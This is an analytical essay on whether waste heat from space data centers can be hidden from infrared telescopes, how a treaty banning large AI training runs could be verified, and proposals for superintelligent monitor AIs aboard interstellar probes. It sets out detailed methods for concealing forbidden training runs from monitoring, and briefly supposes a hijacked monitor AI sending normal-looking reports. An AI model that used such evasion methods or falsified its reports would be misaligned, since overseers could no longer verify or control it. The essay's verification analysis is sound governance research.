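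A ship with a crew or a reactor is far warmer than the sky behind it and can't stop giving off heat, so many people who think about spacecraft regard hiding as hopeless. ToughSF's *Stealth in Space is Possible* (2016), a post on a blog about realistic science fiction, gives "No Stealth In Space" as the first rule that newcomers hear. But detection also depends on somebody having a sensitive telescope pointed the right way. WISE's survey of the whole sky would have missed a source giving off a hundred gigawatts at 40 AU, even if its owner had made no attempt to hide it.

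### Cooler radiators

A colder radiator needs a larger surface to shed the same heat, and it emits at longer wavelengths, where today's telescopes are less sensitive. Emission per unit area depends on the fourth power of temperature, so halving the temperature requires 16 times the area. The table shows this for a gigawatt machine with one-sided blackbody radiators. The last column gives its brightness from 40 AU away if the panels face in all directions.

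| Radiator temperature | Area | Brightest wavelength | Brightness at 12 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.2 km² | 9.7 µm | 6.5 microjanskys |
| 200 K | 11 km² | 14 µm | 4.4 microjanskys |
| 100 K | 176 km² | 29 µm | 0.18 microjanskys |
| 50 K | 2,800 km² | 58 µm | 0.00002 microjanskys |

Cooling the machine to 100 K wouldn't hide it from Webb. It would be too faint to detect near 12 micrometres, where Webb's limit for a three-hour exposure is half a microjansky. But at 21 micrometres it would deliver 5.6 microjanskys, above the limit of about 3.5 for the same exposure. At 50 K, Webb couldn't detect it at any wavelength. Its brightness would peak at about 47 microjanskys near 100 micrometres. The European telescope Herschel, which observed that band until 2013, needed a few thousand microjanskys to detect a source.

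Sunlight makes such low temperatures hard to reach. A dark, rotating body with no power of its own is warmer than 50 K anywhere within 31 AU of the Sun. Even at 40 AU, a black panel facing the Sun would absorb 0.85 watts per square metre, more than its two faces together emit at 50 K. The panels therefore have to stand edge-on to the Sun. Near Earth, even turning them edge-on isn't enough, because the Sun is half a degree wide and some of its light grazes both faces. That light delivers about 1.3 watts per square metre to each face, nearly four times what a surface at 50 K emits.

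The owner could put a shade in front of the panels, as NASA did for Webb, whose five-layer sunshield keeps the telescope below 50 K. At 1 AU, a shade that blocked the full width of the Sun for a gigawatt's worth of two-sided panels at 50 K would need an area of 13 square kilometres and would intercept 18 gigawatts of sunlight. A good mirror absorbs 5 to 10% of that, so the shade would have to shed about as much heat as the computers produce. Farther out, sunlight is weaker and the Sun looks narrower, so at 10 AU the shade would intercept only 18 megawatts.

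Absorbing even a little sunlight can also make a ship harder to hide. In a debate about stealth on the military history blog Naval Gazing (*Open Thread 44*, 2020), one participant calculated that a disc-shaped ship near Earth would warm to 115 K if 1% of its surface absorbed sunlight and the heat spread evenly.

Cold radiators are also heavy. ToughSF's *Permanent and Perfect Stealth in Space* (2018) proposes thin plastic tubes coated with carbon black. A ship would need 69,000 kilometres of this tubing, weighing 26 tonnes, to shed 10 kilowatts at 30 K. Shedding a gigawatt at 50 K would take 340,000 tonnes of it, which would need about 2,300 Starship launches, not counting the coolant and pumps. Shedding a gigawatt at 300 K would take about 260 tonnes.

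One large benefit of a cold radiator is that an ideal engine working between chips at 300 K and a radiator at 50 K could turn 83% of the waste heat back into electricity. The computers could then use a gigawatt while drawing only 167 megawatts from outside, and the radiator would shrink to 470 square kilometres. Under the more realistic formula for engines running at maximum power, the outside supply would be about 410 megawatts. Inefficient computers get the same advantage from Bradbury's nested shells.

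A ToughSF post argues that a cold enough ship is practically invisible. It describes a hull with a cross-section of 1,000 square metres, cooled by evaporating helium to 2.17 K, slightly colder than the sky. The post estimates that a 5-metre telescope would detect this hull only within 43 kilometres. If frozen hydrogen cooled the hull to 13.8 K instead, the distance would be about 6,300 kilometres.

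These detection distances are underestimates, because the calculation requires the ship to be ten times as bright as the background in a one-second exposure. Astronomers routinely detect sources much fainter than the background by measuring the sky beside the target and subtracting it. Hafemeister (1989), in *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space*, describes a military telescope in Hawaii that could detect a signal one-millionth as bright as the background. If a searcher could detect a ship one-thousandth as bright as the background, the detection distances would be a hundred times longer, but the searcher would need long exposures and would have to know roughly how the ship was moving.

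Radiating a gigawatt at 50 K requires a surface slightly larger than Luxembourg, though the panels could be half that size if both faces radiate. Seen from the side, they would block the light of background stars, and any sunlight that reached them would make them visible to ordinary telescopes. The owner's best protection is distance. Seen from 40 AU, Earth is never more than 1.4 degrees from the Sun, so panels that are edge-on to the Sun are almost edge-on to Earth as well.

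Cooling can't fully hide a complete Dyson sphere. Light from other stars would keep it warmer than the microwave background. Wright notes that matching the background would require active cooling and sending the star's energy away in some form other than heat. The background also varies slightly across the sky, so the sphere would have to show a different pattern to observers in each direction.

### Aimed heat

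Directing heat away from the searcher takes fewer resources than emitting it at a lower temperature. A flat radiator with insulation on its back emits from only one side, so it needs twice the panel area of a two-sided radiator to shed the same heat. If 1% of the heat from a 300 K panel leaks through the insulation, the back will settle at about 95 K and emit almost nothing at 12 micrometres.

Directing heat away from an opponent's telescopes works best in the outer solar system, where all of those telescopes are in nearly the same direction. A machine at 40 AU could keep its cold side toward the Sun and send its heat outward, and neither Webb nor any other telescope near Earth would detect it. In low Earth orbit, no direction is safe because other satellites pass on every side.

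A searcher can counter a flat one-sided radiator by placing telescopes far apart. Four telescopes at the corners of a pyramid enclosing the whole search region are enough in principle, because at least one is always on the radiator's bright side. A few more would help when the radiator is nearly edge-on to that telescope. To cover everything within 1.5 AU of the Sun, roughly out to Mars, the four telescopes would have to be about 4.5 AU from the Sun. To cover everything within 40 AU, they would have to be at 120 AU, a distance that took Voyager 1 about 35 years to reach. From 120 AU, even a telescope like Webb could detect the machine only if it emitted at least about 630 megawatts and the searcher knew where to look.

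The owner could also squeeze the heat into a narrower beam, using mirrored cones like those in a torch. Optics limits how far this can go. Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala (2016), in *Life under a black sun*, explain the limit in terms of a quantity called étendue, the area of a beam multiplied by the solid angle over which it spreads. Lenses and mirrors can't reduce étendue, so a narrower beam must leave through a wider opening. For a radiator of area a, an opening of area A and a narrow beam covering a fraction f of the sky,

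A = a/(4f)

To send a gigawatt of waste heat at 300 K into only 1% of the sky, a project would need an opening of about 54 square kilometres. Narrowing that to 0.01% of the sky would take 5,400 square kilometres, more than the radiator area needed to emit the same heat at 50 K.

A hotter radiator can be smaller, which makes its heat easier to aim. But moving heat from cool chips to a hotter radiator requires a heat pump, which needs power. An ideal pump moving a gigawatt from 300 K to 1,000 K would consume 2.3 gigawatts, so the radiator would have to emit 3.3 gigawatts. The opening needed to confine that heat to 1% of the sky would shrink to 1.5 square kilometres. Forethought considered heat pumps for ordinary orbital data centers, where they would save radiator mass, and concluded that they probably weren't worth the trouble.

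The Naval Gazing debate includes a more extreme design, for a warship with a tungsten radiator that glows at 3,695 K. The radiator's beam would cover 0.0008% of the sky. The ship's reactor would run at 10,000 K, so its engine could release heat at 3,695 K without a heat pump. Computer chips can't run that hot, and pumping a gigawatt of their heat up to 3,695 K would take more than 11 gigawatts of power.

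Lasers can't entirely avoid the étendue limit. A laser beam can be extremely narrow, but it carries almost no entropy, so, as Wright explains, some of the energy has to leave as heat. With chips at 300 K and a radiator at 50 K, up to 83% of the heat could leave as laser light, and the rest would still need the cold radiator. The owner would do better to use the laser's share of the energy to run the computers.

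A machine that sent its heat out in a beam covering 1% of the sky would look 100 times as bright from inside the beam, so a telescope there could detect it from ten times as far away. If a hundred telescopes were scattered at random, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was in the beam at any given moment. An owner who knew their positions could try to aim the beam between them, but the machine and the telescopes would all be moving around the Sun, so the gaps would keep changing.

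Hafemeister considered this kind of evasion for a possible ban on nuclear reactors in Earth orbit. General Atomics had suggested hiding a small reactor's heat by surrounding it with a thermal barrier open in one direction, a "radiator in a waste basket". He found several ways to expose it. Reconnaissance satellites in higher orbits would pass through the beam, which was about 90 degrees wide. The less efficient radiator would make the satellite look about ten times larger in visible light. The reactor would also emit gamma rays, which the builders couldn't aim. If suspicion remained, a small rocket could fly past to inspect it. A solar-powered data center wouldn't emit gamma rays, but the other methods would still work.

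### Stored heat

An owner could also store the heat temporarily by using it to warm and melt a material. Ice works well because it absorbs a lot of energy as it melts without getting warmer. Hafemeister applied this idea to a reactor that would run in short bursts to power a weapon. The reactor would deliver 100 megawatts of electricity for 100 seconds and produce about 10¹¹ joules of waste heat, enough to melt 300 tonnes of ice.

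The same method could hide a small training run. The smallest run that the draft treaty would ban, 10²⁴ FLOP, uses about 2.9 × 10¹¹ joules on 2026 Rubin chips. An eight-metre cube of very cold ice could absorb all of it. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need a 170-metre cube.

A ship could instead carry a coolant and vent it once it was warm. Frozen hydrogen absorbs about 4 megajoules per kilogram as it warms to room temperature, so about 70 tonnes of it, less than half a Starship load, would carry away the heat of the 10²⁴ FLOP run. The hydrogen leaves as a thin, cool gas that emits very little infrared light. This is impractical for large, long-lasting projects, because a gigawatt machine would need 8 million tonnes of hydrogen a year.

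For a large project, the best store is a natural icy body. The energy needed to warm and melt each kilogram of ice is

q = ∫ c dT + L

where c is the heat capacity of ice, which falls as the ice gets colder, and L is the heat of melting, 334 kilojoules per kilogram. The integral runs from the body's natural temperature to the melting point at 273 K. For a body at 44 K, the natural temperature at 40 AU, it comes to about 290 kilojoules per kilogram, so q is about 625.

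A gigawatt of heat for a year is 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough to melt 50 million tonnes of ice, or 0.054 cubic kilometres. A ball of solid ice 10 kilometres wide contains 524 cubic kilometres, so it could absorb that heat for nearly 10,000 years. If the power came from a reactor that turns 30% of its heat into electricity, the ice would also have to absorb 2.3 gigawatts of heat from the reactor, and would last about 2,900 years. Comets are often about half empty space, so a real one of this size might last half as long, which is still far longer than any treaty is likely to last.

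The stored heat would take on the order of 50,000 years to diffuse through 2.5 kilometres of solid ice. The reactor would take about 370 years to melt the inner half of the body's radius. If the heat flow through the remaining ice then had time to become steady, about 65 megawatts would reach the surface. The body already absorbs and re-emits about 67 megawatts of sunlight, so the extra heat would warm its surface from 44 to 52 K. No existing telescope could detect that change at 40 AU.

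Escaping gas is a more serious problem. Comets contain frozen carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, which turn to gas long before water ice melts. If they made up 5% of the ice, a gigawatt of heat would release about 80 kilograms of gas per second, and more than three times as much with the reactor's heat included. Gravity on such a small body is so weak that the pressure at its center is only about 3% of the air pressure on Earth. The gas could escape through cracks, carrying dust with it, so the body would form a hazy cloud like a comet's at a distance where comets are usually inactive. An owner could look for a body that had already lost these gases, or try to capture and compress them.

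Building the site would also be conspicuous. The project would have to send a reactor, computers and digging machines to 40 AU, a trip that would probably take years or decades. The equipment would be easiest to detect during launch and while its engines were running. But once the site was buried and working, its heat alone would probably not reveal it.

No ordinary store could hold the energy a star emits over its lifetime. A ball of ice with the mass of Jupiter would absorb the Sun's output for only 36 days. Lifting matter against gravity stores more energy, but Wright calculates that the Sun produces enough to tear itself apart completely in about 30 million years of its 10-billion-year life. The only store he considers large enough is mass itself. The builders could use starlight to make antimatter, but they would have to make more than 4 million tonnes of matter and antimatter every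 second.

### Disguised heat

Heat is hardest to notice beside a much larger source. Loki Patera, a lava lake about 200 kilometres wide on Jupiter's moon Io, gives off around 10¹³ watts, and much of its crust is at 300 to 400 K, about as warm as a data center's radiator. A data center giving off a gigawatt beside it would add one part in 10,000 to the lake's heat output, which changes by far more than that from month to month. But Io orbits within Jupiter's radiation belts, which would destroy ordinary chips unless they were heavily shielded.

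A project could also hide its heat on Mercury, where sunlight delivers 9,100 watts per square metre, so about a tenth of a square kilometre receives a gigawatt. The owner would have to shade the radiators or put them near the poles, because the ground reaches about 700 K at noon and would heat the computers. A close-up survey from orbit could still find radiators in a cold, shadowed crater.

A licensed installation is a more convenient hiding place because the searcher expects it to be warm and the owner can deliver hardware without arousing suspicion. Hafemeister's study shows how a searcher might still notice added hardware. A satellite with 100 square metres of surface at 270 K naturally emits about 30 kilowatts. He considered adding DIPS, a proposed plutonium-powered generator that gives off 19 kilowatts of heat at 330 K. The generator would increase the satellite's total heat by about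 60%, but between 3 and 4 micrometres it would be nearly three times as bright as the rest of the satellite, because a warmer surface emits much more at short wavelengths. To make this comparison, the searcher would need to know the satellite's size and materials well.

That method exposes something warmer than its surroundings, so it wouldn't help if a licensed data center and a secret one used identical radiators. The searcher would have to compare the total heat with the declared power. Ground telescopes have measured the infrared brightness of satellites to within about 4 to 10%, so a secret data center that added a few percent to the total could go unnoticed. At a licensed site of 10 gigawatts, a few percent would be several hundred megawatts.

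A satellite could also disguise its heat by changing the wavelengths at which its surface emits. According to The Debrief's *Stealth Satellites?*, researchers at Zhejiang University have developed infrared camouflage meant to hide satellites from sensors on the ground. A coating that emitted nothing in the two main bands that pass through air would look dark from below, and the satellite could shed its heat at wavelengths that air absorbs. At 300 K, about 61% of a blackbody's emission lies outside these bands, so the radiator would need about 1.6 times the area. A telescope in space would easily detect this remaining emission.

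A satellite could also hide its heat just while an inspector was nearby. Hafemeister warns that an owner could turn a generator away from a passing reconnaissance satellite or slide a cover over its radiator. An AI satellite with a 120-kilowatt load could keep its radiator covered for ten minutes by melting about 215 kilograms of ice, then refreeze it. Pausing the computers would be simpler, but the inspector might also be watching for pauses.

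### The power supply also needs hiding

All these methods deal with the computers' heat, but the power supply gives off heat as well. Near Earth, generating a gigawatt of electricity takes about 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels that are 30% efficient. The panels also absorb sunlight they can't convert to electricity, and they give off this energy as more than 2 gigawatts of heat at roughly room temperature. Even if the owner hid the computers' heat perfectly, the installation would still be brighter in the infrared than the computers alone.

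Solar panels also have to face the Sun, so they can't sit edge-on to it as cold radiators can. In the outer solar system, panels that face the Sun also face Earth. The owner could separate the panels from the computers and send the power by laser or microwave beam. The panels would then look like a power station with no obvious user, and the receiver would add some waste heat.

A reactor avoids the large panels but needs fuel. Supplying a gigawatt of electricity for a year at 30% efficiency means splitting about 1.3 tonnes of uranium-235, which governments already track closely. A reactor also can't cool quickly after shutdown, because its fission products keep decaying and releasing heat. In Hafemeister's example, an American design called the SP-100 would shed 2.4 megawatts of heat while running and still give off 27 kilowatts 20 hours after shutdown. By then its radiator would be at 270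 K, about the temperature of an ordinary satellite, so its heat would no longer identify it as a reactor.

### Black holes and a colder universe

A black hole would hide heat perfectly, because light that falls in never comes out. Opatrný and colleagues imagine the reverse of a Dyson sphere, a shell around a black hole that collects the faint microwave background from outside and sends its waste heat into the hole. With today's background at 2.7 K, a hole with the Sun's mass would provide at most 250 watts of useful power. The black hole at the center of our Galaxy, with about 4 million times the Sun's mass, would provide 4 × 10¹⁵ watts.

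Those figures are small because the background is a weak source of energy. A shell with its own power supply could dump much more heat. By the same geometry, a solar-mass black hole absorbs radiation as if it had a surface of about 740 square kilometres, so the inside of a shell at 300 K could radiate 340 gigawatts into it. The shell's outer surface would need good insulation to stay cold. But the nearest known black hole is about 1,560 light-years away, so this method wouldn't help anyone trying to break a treaty in the solar system.

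A civilisation could hide by delaying its computing until the universe is colder. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations may be doing this now. They call it aestivation, the term for animals sleeping through a hot summer. The microwave background cools as the universe expands, which lowers the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. After about 1.4 trillion years, the background temperature will reach a floor near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by the expansion. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

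A civilisation that wanted as much computing as possible would therefore gather resources early, shut down and wait. Sandberg and colleagues assume it would give off little heat while waiting, which would explain why astronomers haven't found it. They also expect it to prevent natural processes from wasting energy it wants to use later. The billions of stars still shining in our Galaxy don't fit that prediction well.

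Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the hypothesis wrongly assumes a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending it into the microwave background. The universe contains many other things that can absorb entropy, such as any two objects at different temperatures. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the entropy into the colder object. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how much entropy the two objects can still absorb before they reach the same temperature, so waiting for the background to cool gains nothing.

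Waiting would pay only after a civilisation had brought all the matter within its reach to a single temperature. If that matter has heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and the background has cooled to T, the number of bits it can still erase is

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

When T is very small, N is nearly proportional to 1/T, so waiting brings the huge gain that Sandberg and colleagues describe. A civilisation that used each small drop in temperature as it came would get almost nothing after its first round of erasures. But Bennett and colleagues point out that a civilisation could delay even this wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large container and using it as another place to put entropy. It would have a reason to sleep only after using all the accessible matter, including the material for containers.

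Their objection weakens aestivation as an explanation for an empty sky, but it also supports the idea of storing heat. The buried data center at 40 AU does what they describe on a small scale, by putting its entropy into cold ice instead of the sky. Waiting is useless to a treaty violator anyway, since the background takes about 140 million years to cool by 1%.

### The methods compared

The table covers a project that already has a power supply. Unless the owner also hides that supply, its panels, fuel or heat will be another trace of the project.

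| Countermeasure | Where it works | Cost | Remaining trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiators at 50 K | Up to about a gigawatt, beyond roughly 10 AU | 1,300 times the area needed at 300 K, and a sunshade | Far-infrared glow; a huge surface when seen from the side |
| One-sided radiators | Outer solar system, against telescopes near Earth | Twice the panel area, and insulation | Full signal on the bright side |
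| Narrow beam | Where the owner knows the positions of the telescopes | 25 times the radiator's area for 1% of the sky, or a heat pump | A much stronger signal inside the beam |
| Vented hydrogen | Single small training runs | About 70 tonnes for 10²⁴ FLOP on 2026 chips | Thin gas; coolant deliveries |
| Melting an icy body | Gigawatts for centuries or longer | A reactor, and construction far from Earth | Launches and engine heat; escaping gas and dust |
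| Hot natural neighbour | Gigawatts, at a few places such as Io or Mercury | Harsh conditions for chips | Warm spots in close-up images |
| Licensed neighbour | A few percent of the licensed site's power | Secrecy among the site's staff | A mismatch between heat and declared power |
| Black hole | Hundreds of gigawatts at 300 K for one solar mass | A journey of more than a thousand light-years | Almost none, if the shell's outside stays cold |
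| Waiting for a colder universe | Only after using all other places to put entropy | Up to a trillion years without computing | The stockpiled matter itself |

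## Would seeing the heat be enough to enforce a ban?

To enforce a ban on large-scale computing, somebody has to notice a suspicious installation, confirm that it is doing forbidden work, and do both early enough to stop it. Heat can help with the first step. With a long exposure, Webb could find a 70-megawatt machine at 40 AU if it was pointed at the right spot. But heat reveals very little about what a machine is computing, and light from another star is years old when it arrives.

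### Two machines that look the same

Two 100-megawatt data centers could orbit the Sun with identical chips and radiators, one serving licensed models to the public and the other training a forbidden one. Both radiators would settle at 320 K, so a telescope at the same distance from each would record the same light. A larger telescope would measure that light more precisely, but the measurement still wouldn't show which data center was breaking the ban.

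Changes in brightness over time carry a little more information. During training, thousands of chips pause together to exchange results, so their power can swing within seconds. The radiator blurs these swings because it takes time to warm and cool. If each square metre of radiator has heat capacity c, its response time is about

τ = c/(4σT³)

A one-sided aluminium panel at 300 K that weighs 5 kilograms per square metre has a thermal time constant of 12 minutes. A power swing that repeats every ten seconds would therefore be about 460 times weaker in the panel's infrared output than in the chips. Slower patterns would still show. For example, a chatbot may have fewer users at night, while a training run continues at full power. But a violator could run forbidden work during a licensed service's quiet hours, or vary the load of a secret project to imitate a licensed service.

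Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives an example of the same problem between galaxies. Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources for "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run digital copies of Earl. Andy might cheat by running hedonium instead. From space, computers running hedonium would probably look much like computers running copies of Earl, so Earl can't check whether Andy has kept the agreement.

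A treaty can avoid part of this problem by requiring every installation above a certain power to be declared. An undeclared one is then a violation whatever it computes. The 16-chip rule in the draft treaty works this way on Earth. At 40 AU, where natural objects are far colder than a radiator, a telescope could supply most of the evidence of such a violation. A declaration rule wouldn't help if the owner of a declared installation secretly switched it to forbidden work.

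### How old the news is

A telescope shows a distant machine as it was when the infrared light left it. The table gives the delay and how much a project that doubles its power every year would grow in that time. Frontier training runs on Earth were growing at about this rate in 2025.

| Location of the project | Age of the light | Growth before the light arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | Negligible |
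| Mars, at 1.15 AU | 10 minutes | 0.001% |
| 40 AU | 5.5 hours | 0.04% |
| Alpha Centauri | 4.3 years | 20-fold |
| A star 980 light-years away | 980 years | Up to the star's whole output |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | Up to the output of many stars |

If power doubles every D years, it grows in t years by a factor of

2^(t/D)

Suppose a machine at Alpha Centauri doubles its power use every year and has just reached 3 × 10¹⁵ watts, about the least that Webb could detect there. When that light reaches us 4.3 years later, the machine is already using 2^4.3, or about 20, times as much power. A radio order to stop, sent at once, would take another 4.3 years to arrive, and by then the machine would be using about 390 times its original power. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 43 years. If the doubling continued, the machine would have been using all the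 light of Alpha Centauri A for about a decade when the ship arrived.

The project would also have been too faint to detect for most of its history. Growing from one gigawatt to 3 × 10¹⁵ watts takes more than 21 years at this rate, five times as long as the light's journey. Better telescopes could shorten this part of the delay, but not the light's travel time.

Within the solar system, the time light takes to reach us matters much less than the time needed to act on what it shows. A gigawatt of 2026 Rubin chips at 40 AU could do about 7 × 10²⁵ useful operations in the 5.5 hours its light takes to reach Earth, seventy times the smallest run that the draft treaty would ban. A project of that size would therefore finish small forbidden runs before anyone saw it start. A much larger project might take months or years, but reaching it would also take that long. NASA's New Horizons probe, one of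 the fastest ever launched, took nine and a half years to get to Pluto.

### Why Stone wants governance before departure

The delay is most dangerous if a single violation could do irreversible harm. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a civilisation spread across a galaxy could be destroyed by disasters such as self-replicating weapons, hostile superintelligent AI, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest-energy state of space that would spread at the speed of light and tear matter apart. Light from the event that caused vacuum decay would give no useful warning, because the destruction would arrive at practically the same time.

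Settling more stars normally makes a civilisation safer, since a disaster at one star leaves the others unharmed. Stone points out that the effect reverses for disasters that spread, because every independent settlement is another place where one could begin. If each of N star systems has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given century, the probability of at least one disaster in t centuries is

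P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

For instance, if there are 100 million systems and the chance in each is one in a billion per century, P reaches 63% after 1,000 years and exceeds 99% after 5,000. Stone concludes that only extremely widespread and effective governance could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

The calculation assumes that the risk never falls to zero and that the systems act independently. If a particular disaster is physically impossible, having more settlements doesn't add any risk of it. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being physically possible, while Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could trigger it deliberately, even with the best possible technology. Both numbers are guesses, because the physics is unfinished. The settlements also might not act independently, since they might share values or a government that kept them from taking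 such risks.

According to Stone, the governing system would have to spread with or ahead of the settlers, resist any attempt to overthrow or evade it, know every route to a catastrophe, observe all activity along those routes, be able to stop it, and deal with any alien civilisations. Telescopes could help a little with observation, because a project that used a large part of a star's output would give off a lot of heat. But they wouldn't detect dangerous work that needed little power, or reveal what a larger project was for.

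Stone thinks that meeting these requirements might take a superintelligent AI, and acknowledges that the result sounds authoritarian. Stone's conclusions include a ban on interstellar travel until somebody solves the problem. One reader objected that humanity would almost certainly build superintelligence before it had an interstellar civilisation, and that the superintelligence would then control any dangerous technology. Stone replied that the first mission able to start a self-sustaining expansion might leave before superintelligence exists. A later mission could probably catch up with the settlers, but they might refuse to be governed by an AI.

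### A monitor aboard every probe

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion by asking who would punish a violator in another galaxy. The violator's neighbours might learn of the violation only after millions of years. Punishment would take a lot of resources, so each neighbour would have a reason to leave it to somebody else and improve its own defences. If defending a star is easier than conquering one, they might be unable to intervene even if they wanted to. Stone argued in 2025 that attackers would have the advantage, which would make rogue settlements more dangerous to others, but has since come to think that defenders would probably have it.

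The delay also weakens ordinary bargaining. Earl might keep his side of the deal for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated, and warning Andy's other partners could take even longer. But delay alone need not ruin a deal between very patient partners. If Andy cheated on an exchange meant to last a billion years, he would gain two million years of free benefits and lose nearly all the rest. A deeper problem is that Earl can't see what Andy's computers are running, so he might never learn of the cheating. Even perfect patience wouldn't help with vacuum decay, because nobody would be left to retaliate.

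Forethought therefore proposes preventing violations on the spot. Every probe sent to settle another star would carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their rights. Others had suggested the idea before, and a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* mentions it briefly. The scenario calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

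At the destination, the monitor would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would watch for new industry and new AI systems that could threaten its control, and it or a trusted delegate would audit how the colony used its computers. It would also stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the monitor aboard. Otherwise the settlers would govern themselves. They could also ask the monitors to check and enforce trade contracts with other stars, which would let Earl find out what Andy was running.

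Forethought wants the monitors to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across every settlement and the whole future, is far below one. With 100 million settlements, the chance of failure in each over its lifetime would have to be much less than one in 100 million. Forethought accepts that nobody can build such a system today but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make it possible. It also warns against sending the monitors later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower them.

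### The objections to a permanent monitor

Forethought worries most that the monitors could lock in bad rules. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change might prevent moral progress, but narrow or easily changed ones would leave loopholes. Forethought argues that people should settle the rules only after long reflection, and that legitimate authorities should be able to send the monitors updates. It also argues that the alternatives, such as filling the universe with one kind of mind or letting an AI make every important decision, would lock in far more.

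People already disagree about what to protect. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a future in which the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI determines who permanently owns galaxies. A monitor that enforced property rights would protect that distribution. Rules against cruelty to digital minds would be hard to write. The AI Futures Project supplement says that even advanced AI might need considerable reflection to define torture and slavery precisely.

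A flaw shared by all the monitors could be disastrous, because they would hold power over every settlement. Forethought suggests building several different designs that enforce the same rules, but notes that adding designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design independently had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design would put every settlement at a 1% risk. With ten designs, there would be a negligible chance that all were flawed, but an almost 10% chance that at least one was. Using several designs therefore protects well against failures that stay local, but poorly against vacuum decay, where one failure anywhere would be disastrous.

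The monitors would also reduce privacy and freedom. Forethought thinks they might have to watch every large industrial facility, but hopes to limit enforcement to a few very serious harms. The monitors might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies out of contact. Most lives might come after that point, so only a small share of people would live under surveillance. But nothing would then prevent a galaxy's inhabitants from creating enormous suffering within it. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the monitors would enforce only their narrow rules.

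*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar system for Earth, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to audit or stop training runs that might produce a dangerous rival. A consensus of the major powers could amend its duties or retire it. If the United States and China couldn't agree on one system, each might build its own to oversee the other's side. One commenter doubted that AI would solve the political problem, because states can already make strong commitments, for example by threatening nuclear retaliation, but often don't know what they want to commit to. They have also rarely deferred to impartial human judges.

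A reader of the Forethought essay suggested that people gain experience before anyone leaves the solar system, by increasing their resources tenfold at a time and pausing after each step to see what had gone wrong. This would help enforcement, because news crosses the solar system in hours and inspectors can correct mistakes.

### Who has authority between the stars?

Forethought mentions Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Light travels almost 16,000 AU in that time, so by this standard one government could reach every planet in the solar system. Alpha Centauri is about 17 times farther than this limit. But the comparison makes a space government look more capable than it would be. A ship from London to Australia could carry soldiers as well as letters, whereas a spacecraft takes years to reach Pluto and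 a radio message takes hours.

*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) examines what existing law could contribute. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but they keep jurisdiction over the objects and people they send there. Article VI requires a state to give its private companies "authorization and continuing supervision". Nobody has settled what continuing supervision means for a long mission, and a company using technology that its government lacks would be hard to supervise even near Earth.

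Article XII gives states a right to inspect one another's installations, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Haqq-Misra reads it as covering space stations too, but the treaty's wording mentions only sites on the Moon and other celestial bodies. A treaty on computing would therefore need its own clause for free-flying data centers. The article also refers to inspection by visit, which may be impossible at another star. Nobody has yet used this right, so its practical conditions are unknown.

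The distances that make visits impractical also limit control from home. Haqq-Misra expects communication delays to force interstellar missions to make some decisions themselves. A crew would also have to produce its own air, food and spare parts, so its home state would have little to withhold as punishment.

An onboard monitor would deal with the distance, but governments would have to agree to it before launch. Haqq-Misra's working hypothesis, based on earlier treaties, is that major spacefaring states will resist any new international body with authority over them. The United States, for example, has stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention partly because the convention created an authority to govern seabed mining. States would have to give up far more to accept a permanent AI with power over every colony.

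### What remote watching could still do

Infrared telescopes would be most useful for checking what owners and local inspectors report. Suppose the owners of an installation at 40 AU declare one gigawatt of heat, including the heat from its power supply. If the installation radiates evenly in all directions at 300 K, its brightness at 12 micrometres should be 6.5 microjanskys. A measurement of 7.8 microjanskys would imply about 1.2 gigawatts, or 200 megawatts more than declared. The noise in a three-hour Webb exposure would be only about 0.1 microjanskys, so the difference would be clear.

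At this wavelength, a radiator's brightness per watt varies by less than 8% between 250 and 350 K, so inspectors could estimate the total heat without trusting the owner's temperature figure. They would still need to know which way the radiators faced, and errors of several percent could hide tens of megawatts. For a solar-powered installation, the check could reveal undeclared panels but not whether the chips were working harder, because the total heat equals the absorbed sunlight however hard they work.

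Comparing a site's heat with its declared power can reveal extra hardware or an extra power supply, but not forbidden work done within the declared power. To detect that work, a person or a trusted device has to examine the computers, as on Earth. Telescope observations can help determine where and when to send inspectors. If the owner must be notified before an inspection, a continuous record of the site's heat could also show whether computing dropped between the notice and the inspection. An owner who says that a reactor-powered site has closed should be able to show it cooling down.

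Remote watching could also provide a check on an onboard monitor. If someone took over the monitor, its messages home might still look normal. Radio signals and heat radiation both travel at the speed of light, so a report would arrive with the heat emitted the same day, and observers could compare the two. At Alpha Centauri, however, observers using present telescopes could make this comparison only for a machine using at least about 170 times as much power as humanity does, and they could not act on a mismatch for years.
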